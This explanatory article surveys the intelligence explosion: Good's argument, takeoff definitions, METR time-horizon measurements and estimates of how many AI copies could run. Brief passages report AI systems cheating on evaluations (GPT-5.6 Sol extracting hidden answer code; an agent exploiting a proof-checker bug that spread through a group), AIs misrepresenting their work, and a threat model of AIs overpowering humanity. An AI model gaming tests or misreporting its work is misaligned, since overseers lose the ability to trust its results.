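# The intelligence explosion in three stages: human-level AI, its spread across the world, and superintelligence

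## The three stages and where the idea comes from

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Most accounts end in superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that far exceeds humans, including large organisations of experts, in nearly all cognitive work. Writers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, how long it would last and what the world would look like when it began.

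One version of the intelligence explosion has three stages. First, developers build AI of roughly human level, meaning a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Some versions start from weaker systems, and much depends on whether the "person" is an average office worker or a leading expert, and on what an hour of the system's work costs. Second, copies of the system spread through the world's computers, offices, laboratories and factories until there is no room for more, a state called saturation. Third, the AIs or the people directing them make this enormous workforce more capable by running the AIs faster, adding more of them or improving how well they think. This stage is called amplification, and it is supposed to produce superintelligence. The sequence combines ideas from several authors who did not all agree with one another.

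### Why one system can become many

Modern AI models are first trained and then run. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Running the model, or inference, is each later use of it. Both use compute, a word that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses to mean the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working alongside others.

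Suppose a company spends $500 million training a model of one trillion numbers. At two bytes per number, the model is a two-terabyte file. It fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send it to another building in under half an hour. The copy has every ability of the original, and nobody has to repeat the training. A hospital that wants another surgeon, by contrast, has to wait for another person to get through medical school. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a laboratory would teach one automated researcher its job and then copy it, whereas a hundred million human recruits would each need training.

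The company can duplicate the AI for almost nothing, but not the hardware it runs on. Every running copy uses chips and electricity, so the number of copies at work depends on how much compute exists and how much each copy needs.

### From one machine to a better machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. As James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program whose connected units learn from examples). Good thought such networks as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine. The classic statement followed a few years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as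 follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
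5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Barrat points out that later writers often drop the proviso about docility. But the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that did much to spread the idea.

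The definition carries a lot of the weight here. Anyone who grants that a machine beats the best engineers at every kind of thinking has already granted that it beats them at designing machines. What happens after the first redesign is much less settled. An explosion requires each improvement to be larger than the last or to arrive sooner, and the five steps supply no reason to expect either. (The philosopher David Chalmers later rewrote the argument as a chain of explicit premises, which makes gaps of this kind easier to find.)

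Good also starts at a much later point than the three-stage picture does, since the first machine in his argument is already superintelligent. A machine that merely equalled its designers could share their work, but it would need some extra advantage, such as speed or numbers, to outpace them. His argument doesn't require AI to spread across the world either. Each machine designs a better one, and the whole process could take place in a single building while the rest of the world carried on as before.

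In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers would work up from there to the intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and then to that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science had before. Robots and mass unemployment appear in the essay as consequences, with the main machines designing the robots. The number of machines mattered little to Good, because machines that communicated closely enough could act as one, and it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Good ultimately wanted a single machine under the control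 of the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought still treats Good's mechanism as the classic case. It describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which AI designs better software, the software makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI designs even better software.

### Where the worldwide spread comes from

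Other writers added the middle stage, for various reasons. Some focused on the number of AIs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that enough human-level AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them were superintelligent. Aschenbrenner imagines perhaps 100 million copies of an AI that matches expert researchers, all working on AI research and soon running at more than ten times human speed. In his scenario, superintelligence follows, possibly in less than a year, and robotics, rapid advances in other sciences and an industrial explosion come afterwards. His account therefore includes a vast number of AIs but no worldwide spread before superintelligence, since the copies do their decisive work inside an AI laboratory.

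Brian Tomasik most clearly states the opposite expectation, that society as a whole would change first, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. His main reason is commercial. A firm has a strong incentive to sell an AI product as soon as it shows modest gains, because those gains may be enough to win a market. General intelligence probably doesn't need all its components before any of it works, so firms will have partial versions to sell, and these should upend society many times before anyone finishes a fully human-level system. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also thought a sudden and unforeseen jump to superhuman AI unlikely.

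Tomasik also discusses an argument from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. Hall argues that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power on its own would have to outpace the entire world economy, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik adds that becoming software that many people want to install is a good way for an AI to spread. This spread also bears on the last stage, because digital minds might outnumber humans within a few decades of their arrival, and their numbers alone would speed up research. But Tomasik doubts that this would favour any single project, since every wealthy group near the frontier could speed up its research in the same way, and suspects that the research problems would get harder as the researchers got better.

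Much of this rests on an analogy with the history of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which is suggestive at best. But the forecast about partial systems has held up. Sarma and colleagues describe AI already used in search, office tools, logistics and national security, while still treating human-level AI as something to forecast.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, comes closest to describing the whole sequence in one place. It starts from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by a little over eleven each year, which the paper rounds down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten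 billion, so for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people.

The spending trend can't last ten years. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology firms' yearly AI investment at more than $300 billion. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for ten years would multiply that by about 9,500, to well over twenty times the present output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by leaving spending out. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, so a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 worth in six years and just under $1,000 worth in ten. Their examples of work that would become cheap include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Such cognitive work would become a commodity, with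 standard products and interchangeable suppliers. They call this Cognitive Industrialization and expect some degree of it even if frontier AI stops improving.

They add that the same trends may help push frontier AI to human level and then to superintelligence, through bigger training runs, larger collectives of AIs, more computation on each problem and AI that improves AI. This account has all the parts of the three-stage picture but connects them differently. The AI that spreads can be today's AI, which may fall short of human level, and cheap compute is a cause of both the spread and superintelligence. In the three-stage picture, the spread itself has to produce superintelligence, which is a stronger claim that needs its own support.

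### Three questions

Read as a chain, the picture depends on the answers to three questions:

- Can one system become a population? Copying the file is easy. The answer turns on how much hardware exists and how much of it each copy needs.
- Can the population fill the world? Here the obstacles include factories, robots, regulation and the time that firms take to reorganise. Economists call the adoption of a technology after its invention diffusion, and it has often been slow.
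- Does the filled world produce superintelligence? A billion AIs at the level of an average office worker might amount to a very large office. Something has to turn numbers, or the wealth and research that numbers bring, into better thinking.

Whether one stage will happen is a separate question from whether the next will. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when AI has a capability, when that capability is deployed, and when society is transformed. Some of the forecasters they discuss expect human-level AI soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later.

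### What takeoff measures

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Older texts call a fast takeoff "hard" and a slow one "soft". Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, puts a hard takeoff at minutes, hours or days and a soft one at perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. The distinction matters in practice because a soft takeoff may leave people time to step in if the first systems have design flaws.

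Sarma's main point is that takeoff speed measures how fast the AIs' level of intelligence changes, not how fast the world visibly changes. A system could become vastly more intelligent within a week while daily life looked the same. Sarma makes the separate argument that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, since more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. As Sarma says, this holds only if their designers have given them the right goals. If the goals are wrong, a hard takeoff removes the time for correction that makes a soft one attractive.

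Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a hyper-advanced virtual world might look like random noise to outside observers, and that its inhabitants might not notice if everything in it sped up uniformly. If neither group experiences an explosion, it is unclear in what sense one has happened.

Other writers measure takeoff speed differently. Under Christiano's definition, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate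 all of them.

These measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same events. Suppose widespread AI below human level raises world growth to 20% a year for a decade, and then a laboratory builds human-level AI that becomes superintelligent within a few days. This takeoff would be hard by Sarma's definition but slow by Christiano's. Sarma treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate process, which has its own speed and can happen before, during or after takeoff.

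## What "human-level" means as a starting point

Takeoff starts at human-level AI, so nobody can time it without first deciding when AI has reached that level. Writers use at least four tests:

- Matching the median person. Genewein and colleagues call a system human-level if it does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median human of today. They specify today's humans because better tools and education would keep raising the bar.
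- Matching experts. The system has to equal skilled professionals, each in their own field. No human meets this standard across the board, and Genewein and colleagues think such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence already.
- Matching a worker at the same cost. The system has to do a job as well as the person now doing it, for no more than that person's wage.
- Replacing an AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set the bar for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

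A system could pass one of these tests years before another. Suppose an AI proves theorems that no mathematician can prove but often botches expense claims, meeting schedules and other routine office work. Whether it passes the median test depends on which tasks are listed. It might pass if the tasks come from university exams, but it fails if they include everything office workers do in a year, because proving theorems is then only one task among hundreds. It fails the expert test in every field outside mathematics.

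Under the cost test, the answer depends on the job. A research institute might pay $10,000 for a proof that would take a team of mathematicians years, but an accounts department wouldn't pay $10 for an expense claim that somebody has to redo. The system also couldn't replace an AI researcher, who needs some mathematics but also has to find out why a training run went wrong and decide which experiments to run on the available hardware.

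Real systems are also uneven, or "jagged". Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already beat people at many tasks but aren't general enough, so the first system to match the median person on most tasks will be superhuman on many of them. A human-level AI is therefore unlikely to have the same mix of abilities as any particular person.

### What the later stages need

AI has to be useful and cheap to spread through the economy, but a laboratory may pay a very high price for AI that can do the research needed to improve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Few other employers would pay that to support one member of staff. If the cost of the same work fell fourfold each year, the cautious rate that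 Genewein and colleagues use, the bill would fall to about $1,400 a day after two years and $360 after three. (They also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen five- to thirteenfold a year.) An AI could therefore be worth its price in a laboratory a few years before it was in an ordinary office.

There are other reasons to expect research to come first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

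AI could also match people at ordinary office work before it matches them at AI research. A cheap system that handled correspondence and bookkeeping as well as a typical clerk could spread to offices around the world without ever finding a better way to train a model. The three-stage picture fits this case better because the spread comes before amplification, but amplification then requires an ability that the original system lacked.

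The leading companies are trying to automate research itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is much of what distinguishes a researcher from an intern. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect systems to pass their own, very demanding test in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

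### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known attempt to place AI on a human scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time.
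2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

In its simplest form, the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

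*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rounder figure of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of one hour, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

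The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they come to each task without knowing the project. Somebody who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time, so a long horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in that time.

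The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the agent succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have done little for the tasks that it always failed. If failures were pure bad luck, a company could run an agent five times on a task with a checkable answer and expect at least one success 97% of the time.

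### How far to trust the numbers

The pace of improvement is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The data are especially weak for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more. According to Faisal, the newer suite also relies mostly on estimates.

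Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, rather than assuming the relationship. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in how fast AI overcomes harder problems.

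Cheating also distorts the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these attempts.

The biggest limitation of these measurements is that they leave out most of the world's work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar growth in other fields but very different levels, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. METR's main tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, offers a likely reason for the uneven results. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so developers can train models on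 such work by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This method is much harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

METR's November tests included some work of this harder kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

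### Where AI still fails at research

Chan and colleagues list failures that a single horizon doesn't capture. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, misrepresent their work or fail at a task entirely, and then a person has to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. Yet the same systems sometimes beat experts, for example at predicting which research ideas will work. Dishonesty may be the worst of these faults for anyone trying to replace staff, because an employer who has to check everything saves much less labour.

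Internal company figures show the same unevenness. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. All three are part of AI research, so even "replacing an AI researcher" involves several abilities that may arrive at different times.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He calculates that agents complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is loose because Naam infers the longer figures from a general index of capability, and employees may assign tasks that no one could complete. But these problems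 are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own, and the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Success on long, tidy tasks is good evidence that AI is progressing, but not that it can take over a whole job.

### Starting below human level

The intelligence explosion could also start before AI reaches human level. AI below that level is already spreading and can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps improve AI, even if humans still do almost all of the work.

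This help already seems to matter. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because METR had to redact its report heavily.

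In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress keeps rising. A laboratory that permanently doubles its speed gets through ten years of progress in five, but that alone isn't an explosion. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. Two months earlier, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains hadn't reached the level needed to trigger an explosion but were probably getting close. AI's weak spots matter a great deal at this point because the work left to people limits the overall pace. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half one step at a time at their old speed, the laboratory would only double its pace. So the feedback loop can begin with AI that is well below human level in many respects, but it can't go very far until AI takes over most of what people still do.

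### Whether intelligence is a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly objected to ranking intelligence by level in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't place squirrels above or below people on a single scale of intelligence.

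Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a unit of AI capability that works like a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. One more point on a benchmark might reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Test scores can roughly rank models, but they can't establish that one is twice as capable as another or that capability is growing exponentially.

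The obvious way to get a single number is to average over many tasks, but the ranking can then depend on how the tasks are weighted. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as a reference point. It averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler ones. Suppose the theorem prover scores 100 for proofs and 20 for office work, while a clerk scores 10 and 60. With equal weights, the AI wins by 60 to 35. If office work counts for 90% of the total, the clerk wins by 55 to 28. A system comes out ahead under any choice of weights only if it is better at everything. Kelly's objection is therefore strongest against "human-level", where the AI is better at some things and people at others, and weaker against a system that beats people at nearly everything.

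Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that they don't need a scale for intelligence, because the argument only requires AI to do certain jobs. A company doesn't have to define intelligence to find out whether an AI runs its experiments as well as its staff do. Ord says recent economic models avoid the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence". They assume that AI already does research as well as a human and then track its computational efficiency, or how much research it does with a given amount of compute. Doubling the efficiency doubles the amount of research labour, and both quantities have ordinary units.

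This answers Kelly about how the process starts, but leaves a gap in the account of its later stages. Ord says such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. He thinks it may serve as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but that part still needs to be modelled. Being good at AI research also doesn't guarantee equal progress in other fields. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test a change to their own software quickly, while advances in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world results.

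## How many copies of a human-level AI could run

If research labour is what drives an intelligence explosion, it matters how much of it one company's hardware could supply. The calculation starts with a division:

copies = available compute ÷ compute that one copy uses

A copy isn't the same as a worker, because AIs may work faster than people and can carry on all night. A second step converts copies into workers:

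workers = copies × speed × (hours per day ÷ 8)

Speed here is relative to a person doing the same job. A copy that works three times as fast as a person, 24 hours a day, does the work of nine people working eight-hour days.

Language models allow a simpler estimate. They produce text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Dividing the tokens a company's hardware can generate in a day by the tokens an AI needs for one person's daily work gives the number of human workers the AI could match. This estimate doesn't require knowing how fast each copy runs, because a few fast copies can do roughly as much as many slow ones.

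### A worked example

OpenAI makes a good test case because it has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres.

1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts that capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick.
2. OpenAI also needs hardware for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, puts the share that runs models at about 44%. That comes to 750,000 H100s.
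3. In the same estimate, 480,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations a day, since chips in practice reach only 5–30% of their top speed. In proportion, 750,000 would perform 1.6 × 10^25.
4. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, needs somewhere between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. At 250 billion, the hardware can generate 64 trillion tokens a day.
5. Suppose an AI uses a million tokens to do what a skilled professional does in an eight-hour day. The hardware could then do the daily work of 64 million professionals.

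If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, this would take about 7.4 million copies running at any moment, far fewer than 64 million. Each would work at nearly three times human speed for three times as many hours, and so do the work of almost nine people.

The total applies only to tasks the AI can do at all. If GPT-5 can't do a job, running millions of copies of it won't help much.

The table gives the number of workers when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

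| Input | Value in the example | Workers if ten times smaller | Workers if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that runs models | 750,000 H100s | 6.4 million | 640 million |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 640 million | 6.4 million |
| Tokens per day of human work | 1 million | 640 million | 6.4 million |

If all three inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 64,000 or as high as 64 billion, but that is very unlikely. Some of the inputs are also much better known than others. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total hardware in 2025 ran only from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100s. The number of tokens in a day's work is far less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, or 800,000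 to 8 million in an eight-hour day.

Estimating from spending instead of chips gives a smaller number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or almost $110 million a day. If half of that bought tokens at $10 per million, the price Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, it would buy 5.5 trillion tokens a day, enough for 5.5 million workers. This is probably too low, since Anthropic presumably pays less than the retail price for its own tokens, but it is a reason not to treat 64 million as a conservative estimate.

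Any such number also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Why published estimates differ

Published estimates range from a hundred workers to hundreds of millions. The lowest comes from *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016), written for the research group AI Impacts. One of the highest comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes.

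| Estimate | Hardware | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | All the world's computers in 2016 | 10^18 operations a second | 100 to 1,000 |
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | The compute that trained the first human-level AI | 10^14 operations a second | About 300 million for a year |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | A forecast for 2027, with half the chips kept for experiments | 6,000 tokens an hour | 100 million, day and night |
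| Epoch AI | OpenAI's in 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's in 2026 | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |

In 2016, no figure was available for how much compute a fairly general AI uses, so Grace used published estimates of the human brain's computing power instead. These ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's hardware would have added only a hundred to a thousand minds. Even at the lowest estimate, it would have added fewer than 100 million, or about 1% of the human population.

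More hardware has changed this answer, but the choice of brain estimate still matters more. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so these chips would make 15,000 minds at Grace's median. At 10^15 operations a second, the brain estimate that Epoch AI uses, they would make 15 million. Epoch AI also applied that figure to OpenAI's hardware alone and got about 100,000 workers. (It describes this as 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million, but its own numbers make the gap about 60-fold.)

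A copy of GPT-5 in the worked example uses only 2.5 × 10^13 operations a second, slightly less than Grace's lowest estimate for the brain. This is why calculations based on today's models give so many more workers. But GPT-5 isn't a human-level AI, and nobody knows whether one could run on so little computation.

Karnofsky's estimate rests on the idea that training an AI takes far more compute than running it. He takes his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or 300 million copies for about a year each. Each copy could do anything a person can do working remotely.

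The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute each copy needs. Suppose that training takes 5 × 10^26 operations instead, and that a copy needs as much compute as GPT-5 does in the worked example. The training compute would then run about 630,000 copies for a year, doing the work of 5.5 million people if each copy replaces almost nine.

Readers of Karnofsky's post also asked whether the hardware would still be available after training, since a developer that rented its chips might have spent its whole budget. One reply was that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. That seems likely, though finding the chips could take some time.

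Aschenbrenner's estimate of the number of expert AI researchers is much higher than Chan and colleagues' estimate, mostly because he assumed that each would use fewer tokens a day. He expected the chips of 2027 to generate about a trillion tokens an hour, or 24 trillion a day, which isn't far from Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion for OpenAI in 2025. He also assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, so an eight-hour day takes 48,000 tokens. At that rate, half of the chips would supply 250 million eight-hour workers. Chan and colleagues instead use 500,000 tokens, the average output of AI models in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research. With that figure, half of Aschenbrenner's chips would supply 24 million workers, which is close to Chan and colleagues' own estimate of 20 million.

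Counting the tokens that models use on real tasks is the better method, because an AI may need far more or far fewer words than a person to solve a problem. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than an estimate based on a human translator's thinking time would predict. But a model that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily achieve as much as an expert in the same time. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million copies.

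Aschenbrenner also suggests running fewer copies at higher speed, with one million researchers working at about 100 times human speed. He uses a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which a developer can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that is k² times faster. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy that works 25 times as fast, so total output falls by four-fifths.

Aschenbrenner seems to have applied this rule to the wrong number. His 100 million are human-equivalents, and if the AIs already work at five times human speed, 20 million copies could do the same work. Speeding these up to 100 times human speed would leave about 220,000 copies, not a million. A laboratory might still prefer the faster copies for work that has to be done in sequence, where extra copies would sit idle.

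### How fast the number could grow

Genewein and colleagues illustrate how a small number of copies could become a large one. They suppose that the first AI to match the median person is so expensive that only 1,000 copies can run. Its abilities then stop improving, but effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. There would be 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five, or a million copies working 100 times faster. (Under Steinhardt's rule, it would be 100,000 faster copies.)

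Starting with 1,000 copies is a pessimistic assumption by today's standards. If they shared the 750,000 H100s in the worked example equally, each copy would have 750 chips.

The growth rate is more questionable. It includes a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending on hardware, which compounds to almost a hundredfold over five years. Without that extra spending, better hardware and algorithms would multiply the population by 4.5 each year, giving 1.8 million copies after five years rather than 100 million.

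The algorithmic part of the estimate draws heavily on the cost of training models, but the number of copies depends on the cost of running them. Aschenbrenner notes that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running. Prices give more direct evidence of running costs. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of running a human-level AI fell that fast, a budget that initially paid for 1,000 copies would pay for 370 million after five years. Genewein and colleagues also cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI populations could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into nearly 10 billion over the same period.

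All these projections count copies of a model that has stopped improving. If AI keeps getting better, developers may use the savings to run more capable models instead of more copies. Aschenbrenner assumes roughly this when he expects the price per token of the best models to stay about the same. The number of copies of the best model would then grow only as fast as the hardware. At Genewein and colleagues' rates for hardware and spending, 1,000 copies would become about 740,000 in five years, while older and weaker models would become extremely cheap.

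### From copies to workers

A million copies may also do less than a million people would, because they make the same mistakes. Human professionals have had different teachers, employers and failures, so one often notices what another has missed, whereas copies of a model have all had the same training. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of the serious bugs in a program. If five reviewers' mistakes were independent, all five would miss only about 0.03% of the bugs. If they all had the same blind spots, five reviewers or even a million would still miss 20%.

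Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since chance and different instructions make their answers vary. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, which suggests that the overlap between copies is large. A company could mix models from several developers to reduce this overlap, but it would need access to its rivals' models.

Genewein and colleagues say that human groups owe their collective intelligence mainly to working in parallel and to having members with different specialities. Today's AI groups work well in parallel, but their specialisation is often superficial, because a developer may simply tell one copy to act as a tester and another as a designer. It is still unclear whether near-identical AIs can gain much from dividing up their work in this way.

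Copies have advantages as colleagues. They can exchange information very quickly, and an AI chief executive could come close to talking to every employee. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a human chief executive can't do this. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could pool what they learn on the job and so pick up missing skills much faster than people do.

The same fast communication can spread bad behaviour. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no official way to stop the cheating.

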